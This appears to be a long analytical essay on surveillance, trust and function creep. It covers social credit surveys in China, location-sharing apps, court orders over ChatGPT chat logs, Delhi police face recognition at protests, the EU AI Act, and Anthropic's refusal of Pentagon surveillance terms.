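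The difference shrinks when friends carry the recorder. A man who wears an AI pendant to lunch with a friend isn't an informer, and he may only want help remembering what she said. But she has to trust him not to show the transcript to the wrong people, and she also has to trust the company that stores it and any court that might demand it. If she later learns that he recorded her without telling her, she may feel much as people did when they opened their Stasi files, although far less would be at stake. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who wear such devices lose their friends' trust, and the Stasi results come from circumstances too different to predict it.

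### What Chinese citizens say about social credit

China's social credit system is a collection of schemes that reward or punish people, companies and officials according to their records. It doesn't give every citizen a single national score, as many in the West believe. Much of it concerns businesses and people who ignore court orders to pay their debts. But *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, from Stanford University's research centre SCCEI, notes that protesting or misbehaving on the subway can also hurt someone's record, and that some cities restrict travel for people with bad records.

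In an online survey of about 2,200 people, reported in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, Kostka (2019) found that some 80% approved of the systems and hardly anyone disapproved. Support was strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. MERICS, a German think tank, writes in *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) that Western commentators often take the lack of resistance to mean that Chinese people care less about privacy, but that it is hard to find out objectively what Chinese people think.

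Kostka's respondents may have been approving of something fairly harmless. Most used a commercial scheme such as Zhima Credit, which offers perks, while very few said they belonged to a government one. Well-off city dwellers get the most from those perks and probably have the least reason to expect punishment.

*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) describes an experiment that tested whether people would still support China's social credit system if they knew more about it. The researchers told some of 750 college students in three regions that the state could use the system for repression. This lowered support by 12%, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. Telling students that the system helps keep social order didn't raise support, probably because they had heard it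 before. Of 650 state media reports about the system, 2.8% portrayed any of it negatively.

In a separate survey of 2,028 Chinese internet users, those who had learned about the system from state media supported it more. People who rely on state media may already like the government more, so the experiment is better evidence that information matters. Most of the support survived the experiment, which shows that ignorance explains only part of it. Guo and Kostka argue in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that propaganda helps build support by making digital control seem normal while hiding how intrusive it is.

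This survey evidence assumes that people answer honestly, and a respondent who thinks the state may read her answers has good reason not to. Researchers can avoid this problem with a list experiment. They show people several statements and ask only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single statement. Half the respondents get an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. In 2024 Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported that more than 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did in list experiments.

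That study was about the party, and people may feel freer to criticise a credit scheme, but it is still a strong reason not to take Kostka's 80% at face value. The drop that Xu and colleagues found is more believable than the starting level, because both groups of students had similar reasons to be careful. Students who had just read about repression may have had more reason to hide their doubts, which would mean the true drop was larger.

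### Parents, partners and the dot on the map

Families now track each other with apps such as Life360, which shows relatives on a shared map and reported about 92 million monthly users in autumn 2025. Parents who use such apps mostly describe them as a safety measure. "It's about safety not snooping", a 2023 study of Australian parents by Jane Mavoa and colleagues, takes its title from this view.

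Parents who track a teenager learn where she is, but not much about what she is doing there. In 2000 the psychologists Margaret Kerr and Håkan Stattin studied about 1,200 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. They found that parents learned about their children's lives mainly because the children chose to tell them, and much less through rules and questioning. Skyler Hawk and colleagues followed nearly 500 Dutch families over several years, and reported in 2013 that teenagers who felt their parents had invaded their privacy became more secretive, and that their parents then knew less about them.

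Both studies predate the wide use of location apps, and neither was an experiment. Parents also snoop because a child is already hiding something, although following the same families over time makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. A location map may not feel like an invasion if the whole family agreed to it and the children can also see their parents on it.

Couples can start sharing their locations for convenience and come to treat it as an obligation. Australia's online safety regulator reported in 2025 that nearly one in five people aged 18 to 24 thought it was reasonable to expect to track a partner whenever they liked. Someone who switches sharing off after two years has to explain why, even if she only wants to hide a trip to buy a present. A partner who checks her location before asking where she has been never finds out whether she would have told him the truth. A partner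 who is already controlling can also use her location to enforce his rules.

Family members who use a location-sharing app have to trust the company that runs it as well as each other. In 2021 the news site The Markup reported that one such app, Life360, was selling users' precise location data to data brokers. The following month, the company said it would stop most of these sales.

### Companies that keep conversations

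Far more than a billion people use AI, but that doesn't show that they trust AI companies with what they type. A student may trust a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis without having any view about who stores her question. In a 2023 Pew survey, 70% of Americans who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly. O'Neill would give more weight to what people do than to what they tell pollsters, but she warns that actions are poor evidence of trust when people have no real alternative. Chatbot users have some alternatives, such as temporary chats or models that run on their own computers. These are usually less convenient or less capable, so many users are probably relying on companies they don't much trust.

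AI companies have given users some reasons for caution. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six leading American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had previously done so only with permission. That August it asked consumer users to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already set to yes, and extended storage to five years for those who left it on. Anthropic announced the change openly, but users who had picked the company for its old policy learned that the policy could change. The same summer, private-sounding ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google searches. People who shared links to them had ticked a box to make them searchable, and some evidently hadn't understood what that meant. OpenAI withdrew the option.

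A company can also try to make trust less necessary. Apple says that the servers it built for its AI features in 2024 keep nothing after answering a request. It publishes the software they run so that outside researchers can inspect it, and iPhones will send data only to servers running published software. This is close to the specific, checkable information that O'Neill asks for. Hardly any iPhone owners will check the software themselves, so most are trusting the researchers, who have less reason than Apple to overlook a fault.

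### India

Almost every Indian adult has an Aadhaar number, and many say they trust the system. In a 2019 survey of about 167,000 people by the consultancy Dalberg, 92% were satisfied with Aadhaar and about 90% believed their data was safe. Most of those who used it for food rations, public work or pensions said it had made these services more reliable. Local officials or shopkeepers had often cheated these people, and a fingerprint record gave them something else to rely on.

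Critics of Aadhaar can fairly reply that people who need a number to collect food can't really refuse one, and that few of them could know whether their data was safe. Aadhaar's benefits are also less certain than people's satisfaction with it. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a randomised trial of fingerprint checks for subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand. The checks alone didn't reduce theft from the programme, and people who hadn't previously linked an Aadhaar number received 10% less food because the checks, which were meant to catch fraud, couldn't confirm their identity.

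India took the opposite approach to Germany's with its Covid tracing app, Aarogya Setu. People downloaded it more than 100 million times in about six weeks, and for part of that time the government required every public and private employee to use it. The government softened the rule after objections, including some from privacy campaigners who asked who could see the data. The download figures don't show how many people installed the app because they trusted it and how many did so because their jobs required it. In October 2020, India's information commission reprimanded several government bodies for failing to give a citizen a clear answer about who had created the app.

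## Limits on the record, how they loosen and what has held

People who installed India's contact-tracing app struggled to find out who had made it. Singaporeans knew who ran their app, and a minister had assured them of its purpose, but the police could still get the data.

### How a tracing app reached the police

Function creep often starts when a system stores data for a narrow purpose that most people accept. Later, someone needs the data for something else, and a small change in the law, or in how officials interpret it, gives them access.

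Singapore's government launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones with the app swapped codes over Bluetooth when they were near each other and kept the codes for 25 days. If a user caught Covid, officials uploaded the codes from her phone and decoded them to find the people she had been near. In June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, said the data was "purely for contact tracing. Period."

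The new need was a murder investigation. Singapore didn't have to change any law, because its Criminal Procedure Code already let police order people to hand over data. Another minister confirmed this in parliament in January 2021, when nearly four in five residents were using the app or a token that did the same job. Balakrishnan said he hadn't had the code in mind when he made his promise at a press conference. That is believable, but a minister's promise can't override a statute.

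After public criticism, parliament passed a law within weeks that confirmed the police's power to use the data but limited it to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. People had installed the app on different terms, though many would want the police to use the data to find a kidnapped child. The government had also been planning to require the app for entry to busy places. In 2023 the government shut the system down and said it had deleted the identifiable data, except what the police had kept from the murder case.

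A law against reusing records is stronger than a promise, but it can fail too. In late 2021, police in Mainz, Germany, were looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant. They got the details of 21 customers from Luca, a check-in app, after the local health office pretended that someone at the restaurant had been infected. German law forbade this, and prosecutors apologised. Germany's official tracing app, by contrast, kept its contact records on people's phones, so no office had a list of contacts to hand over.

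### Faces at Jantar Mantar

Delhi's police acquired face recognition in 2018, during a court case about tracing missing children. In December 2019 the Indian Express reported that they had used it to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister, Narendra Modi, against faces filmed at earlier protests. After riots in 2020, the home minister said software had identified more than 1,100 people using voter and driving-licence records. Parliament had not passed a law for any of this. In July 2026, Kava and Karunakaran noted in a News Minute explainer that India still had no dedicated law on face recognition.

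That summer, tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site, after someone leaked the national medical entrance exam. Many supported the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical group named after a remark by India's Chief Justice about unemployed young people. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes AI cameras on the surrounding streets, a tower that recorded around the clock, drones, and photographers the police had hired. At least one officer wore Meta's smart glasses. A van with eight cameras checked the faces of people walking past against police databases.

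William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told the reporters that he "always felt watched". He also said he had seen police at a metro station detain students they recognised from footage by their bags or masks. Identifying people this way doesn't require face recognition.

In the Delhi High Court, the government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, defended the filming. According to ANI's *Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy* (2026), he said police film every protest so that they can identify whoever is responsible if something goes wrong. Organisers agree to follow the standing order on demonstrations, and protesters post their own videos. He called a claim of privacy in a public place "ironical".

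These points are reasonable for filming, because officers who can identify the one person who threw a stone have less excuse for punishing everyone nearby. They are weaker for face recognition, which can identify someone who has done nothing. Protesters with phones can film the police, which gives them something like Brin's city where anyone can look through the cameras, but they can't run an officer's face through a police database.

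Nandita Rao, for the petitioner, relied on the Supreme Court's 2017 Puttaswamy judgment, which made privacy a fundamental right. Under that judgment, the state may restrict privacy only if the restriction has a legal basis, serves a legitimate purpose and is proportionate. Rao accepted that police may record protests for legitimate purposes, but objected that no law governed how they collected, stored and used the recordings. "Even for telephone tapping there is a protocol," she said.

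In *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, Roy reports the fuller defence that the police gave the Supreme Court in August. They said the system looked only for people with criminal records and did not keep profiles of anyone else. Between 20 and 26 July it identified 2,873 such people, 92 of whom were linked to more than ten cases each. If the police keep nothing about other people, that is a valuable limit, but the software still has to measure every face in view to check whether it is on the list. The police also described the people on the list as accused of serious offences, and an accused person may be innocent.

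The 2,873 figure counts matches but doesn't show how many were correct. In a crowd of tens of thousands, even a 1% error rate would produce hundreds of false matches, and an officer would see each misidentified person as a suspect at a protest.

AA Rahim, an opposition member of parliament, asked the Supreme Court to stop mass biometric surveillance of peaceful protests until Parliament passes a law on it. His petition alleges that police used a mobile fingerprint app as well as facial recognition (Chatterjee, *CPI(M) MP moves Supreme Court against use of facial recognition tech*). It adds that the police had once said they wanted facial recognition only for tracing missing people and identifying the dead, and that they had done no privacy assessment before using it on crowds (The Pioneer, *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest*, 2026). His lawyer told the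 judges that private companies were hosting the data. Rahim wants those companies to delete it permanently (Hindustan Times, *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition*, 2026).

A 2022 law lets Indian police keep an arrested person's fingerprints, photographs and other measurements for 75 years, though they should generally destroy these records if the person is a first-time suspect and is acquitted. Rahim argues that the law doesn't cover people who merely attend a protest.

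The Supreme Court agreed to hear Rahim's case on 13 August. The same day, the same three judges turned away Narendra Kumar Goswami, the lawyer who wanted the government to disclose its high-risk AI systems. He had also asked for an expert committee to write binding rules and bias audits within six weeks. The Pioneer reports that the judges told him to send his petition to the government as a set of suggestions, although he had already sent the government suggestions in February. They expressed no opinion on whether he was right.

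The judges were willing to examine one police force's cameras but not to design rules for the whole state. That is a defensible view of a court's role, but it leaves the government to write rules that restrict itself, and people who dislike the result can do little except sue after each new use.

Challenging surveillance in court takes time. *Jantar Mantar Protests* (Prasad, 2026) reports that in July the Delhi High Court suggested that the petitioner there examine the police's procedures and the data protection act and then file a fresh case. The education minister had resigned three days earlier, and the protests were over. On 3 November the Supreme Court asked for a response to another challenge to face surveillance at protest sites, and one judge asked what privacy people can reasonably expect in public (Jain, 2026, *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*). *When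 does surveillance violate privacy?* (Saluja and Thyagarajan) describes a debate later that month in which two former chief justices questioned the safeguards on state surveillance. The Supreme Court had not settled the question by early December.

### Chats that users had deleted

Courts can also loosen a limit. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and she wanted to know whether people who used ChatGPT to copy articles were especially likely to delete their chats.

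This was an ordinary step for a judge, since parties to a lawsuit generally have to stop destroying possible evidence. But the people who had deleted their chats, such as someone who had told ChatGPT about her divorce, were not parties to the New York Times suit, and nobody consulted them.

The two sides later agreed to end the order. OpenAI no longer had to keep chats that users deleted from 26 September 2025 onward, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It agreed to keep the data it already held, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. An update to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes this data as dating from April to September 2025. A chat deleted by a user in Chicago in July 2025 may therefore still be stored, though this is unlikely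 if the user was in Leeds.

The publishers also asked for a sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the claims and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. Wang refused, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Chats that copied no articles could still matter because OpenAI was claiming fair use of the articles, and the publishers wanted to see how people used ChatGPT in general.

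Stein thought the privacy protections were adequate. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists them: the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the publishers' side may do with the chats. Removing details is weak protection, since AI has identified people from posts that didn't include their names. The protective order probably protects users more, because lawyers who broke it would risk punishment and gain nothing by identifying a stranger.

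The copyright suits were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. So by December, OpenAI's normal deletion rules applied again to new chats, but the company had kept the older ones for more than a year past their deletion date. A judge in another case could issue a similar order.

### Lawyers, prosecutors and police

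Some users talk to a chatbot as they would to a lawyer or a doctor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that these conversations should have similar legal protection but didn't.

Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges in New York, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work through his defence and later sent the results to his lawyers. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the results. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy gave Heppner no good reason to expect confidentiality.

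That same month, a judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself in an employment case. He applied a separate rule that covers documents people prepare for a lawsuit, and he treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person to whom she had revealed her strategy. The two rulings are compatible because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude, whereas the woman was acting as her own lawyer. Other judges don't have to follow either ruling, and neither would help someone who asked a chatbot about a lump in her neck, since she was not preparing for a lawsuit.

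Companies can also choose to give chats to the police. In 2025, OpenAI's rule was to do this only when its reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. That June, it banned a user in British Columbia who had described gun violence. Some staff wanted to alert the police, but the company decided the messages didn't meet its standard. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would now report such an account.

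OpenAI's decision to change the rule is understandable, but it is function creep too, because the company began reading chats to enforce its own terms of use and now also uses them to give the police leads. Far more people write about violence than commit it, so a rule that reported every alarming message would mostly send the police to harmless users, including novelists and people with intrusive thoughts. These visits would attract much less attention than a single attack by a user OpenAI had not reported, so the company has more reason to loosen the rule again than to tighten it.

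### Deletion and its exceptions

In *Delete* (2009), the internet scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that people used to forget by default because keeping information took effort and money, and that digital storage has made keeping it the default, so forgetting now takes effort. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist who mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s in an article he wrote, not expecting a border guard to read it. In 2006 an American border guard looked him up online, found the article, and refused to let him into the country.

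Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people set an expiry date whenever they save a file, after which software would delete it. Unlike penance in the Saroddhara, deletion wouldn't require the person to repent or pay. He knew an expiry date wouldn't stop anyone who had copied the file from keeping it, and he mainly wanted people to get used to the idea that information has a useful life. Machine reading makes the copying problem worse, because the expiry date would also have to cover every summary software had made of the file.

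Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have data about them erased. It applies, for example, when a company no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws the consent on which the company relied. The exceptions include free expression, legal duties, historical archives and legal claims. Most of the exceptions are sensible, because if anyone could erase anything, a fraudster could remove the evidence against him.

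The right grew out of a case that Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, brought against Google. Searches for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to pay debts, which he had since settled. In 2014 the EU's highest court told Google to remove the links from searches for his name. The newspaper could keep the notices online. This is a better model of forgetting than it may seem, because it resembles an old newspaper in a library: a historian can still find the notice, but an employer who types in a name does not come across it by accident. (Costeja González himself became famous for the debts he wanted people to forget.)

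European law is probably also why the deal over ChatGPT's deleted chats left out European users, but the American order had already covered them for months.

Data protection rules can require storage as well as deletion. India published rules in November 2025 that will make companies keep personal data and logs of how they used it for at least a year, partly so that the state can ask for them. The duty applies even if the user closes her account.

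### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act forbids some uses of data even if people consent. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned software that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies may not build face databases by scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage. The article also bans some social scoring and generally stops police from using live face recognition in public places.

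Police may still use live recognition to find a kidnapping victim, prevent an attack or locate a suspect in certain serious crimes, if national law allows it. They usually need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. The van at Jantar Mantar would be hard to fit into these exceptions, since it was scanning for anyone on a long list.

The ban covers matching faces as people walk past, but not storing the footage and searching it a week later. For a protester, being identified a week later may be no better than being identified on the spot. The act treats these later searches as high-risk, so police may carry them out if they have safeguards. In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules from August of that year to December 2027. They left the surveillance bans unchanged and added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

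Hungary tested the ban almost at once. In spring 2025 its parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to forbid Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Legal experts said this use of face recognition broke the AI Act, since attending a march is not a serious crime. The government could reply that police would match photographs afterwards rather than use live recognition. Well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and police said they would not penalise the participants, probably more because of the size of the crowd than because of Article 5.

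### Storage the keeper can't read

A company can't hand over records it doesn't have. In 2016 a grand jury in Virginia demanded records about two users of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Signal could supply only the dates on which one of them had created an account and last connected. This limit didn't depend on officials' restraint, and a new government couldn't have loosened it by reinterpreting the law.

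Police can still get messages from the phone at either end, as the Ugandan police reportedly did, or from a recipient who kept them. Governments can also pressure the company. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple instead stopped offering British customers its strongest encryption for backups, but kept it available elsewhere. That summer, American officials said Britain had dropped the demand, but newspapers later reported a new order that covered only British users.

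This kind of encryption also suits messages better than chatbot questions, because Signal can carry a message without reading it, while a chatbot has to read a question to answer it. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a system like Apple's AI servers, which read the question and then keep nothing.

### When a supplier refuses

Anthropic's contract with the US military ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, using a power that Congress meant to keep equipment from firms such as Huawei out of American weapons. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel explains that Amazon, Google and other contractors would then have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work.

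Patel has some sympathy for the military, since an army can't safely depend on a supplier that might decide its terms had been broken and cut it off, especially when a term is as vague as "mass surveillance". He thinks the Pentagon could fairly have bought from someone else, but was wrong to try to ruin Anthropic instead.

The Pentagon answered that the law already forbids mass surveillance, so Anthropic had nothing to worry about. Patel replies that officials can interpret the law in secret. After 2001 the National Security Agency had authority to collect phone records "relevant" to an investigation, and its lawyers argued that nearly every phone record in America was relevant because some might be useful one day. A contract that bans a use by name is harder to reinterpret this way, provided the supplier can find out what the customer is doing.

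A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in March 2026. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. Anthropic lost the business, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. After criticism, OpenAI added wording to that agreement against deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, which partly restored the limit.

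Patel doubts that refusals can hold for long. He expects open models, which anyone can download and run, to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028, and the government could then use one without asking anybody. This may happen sooner than he expects. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public ones. That model is Chinese, which might deter the Pentagon, but the best American one was only about six months behind. Describing camera footage also doesn't require the best model, as Patel's own cost estimate assumes.

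Microsoft ran into the same difficulty with storage. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services in September, but by then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

Patel still thinks Anthropic was right to refuse, because once the technology is cheap, little will restrain a government except a shared expectation that "this is not something we do here". A company that accepts a large loss makes that expectation more visible. He also wants laws on how governments may use AI, which would apply whichever model an agency used.

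### An order that lasted five days

On 28 November 2025 India's telecoms ministry ordered phone makers to install an app called Sanchar Saathi on every new phone within 90 days. The app helps people block stolen phones and report fraud, both of which are serious problems in India. The order also required manufacturers to make sure users couldn't disable the app's functions. When the order became public, opposition politicians called the app a snooping tool, and digital rights groups asked why an app for reporting stolen phones had to be compulsory. The minister said people could delete it, which was hard to reconcile with the order. On 3 December the government withdrew the requirement.

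The government said it no longer needed to insist because so many people were downloading the app voluntarily. An opinion article in The Wire instead credits Apple and Google, which it says refused to comply. Reuters had also reported that Apple planned to object. Protest and corporate refusal probably helped each other, since a company can defy a government more comfortably when the public is angry too, and politicians notice when an order may fail. The Wire article exaggerates when it describes the app as able to record everything on a phone, and it gives no evidence for this. Critics could make their case without proving that the app was spying on anyone, by asking what a later update might do once the app was on hundreds of millions of phones and nobody could turn it off.

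The order was also short and easy to explain. Their timing was good too, because the order was not yet in force and the government had no database to give up and no agency that relied on one. The protesters at Jantar Mantar, by contrast, faced a system that Delhi's police had been using for years.

The app remains available. The Wire expects the government to make it compulsory by another route, for example by requiring it to update Aadhaar details. That is speculation about the government's motives, but there is a precedent in Aarogya Setu, which the same government required employees to use for a time.
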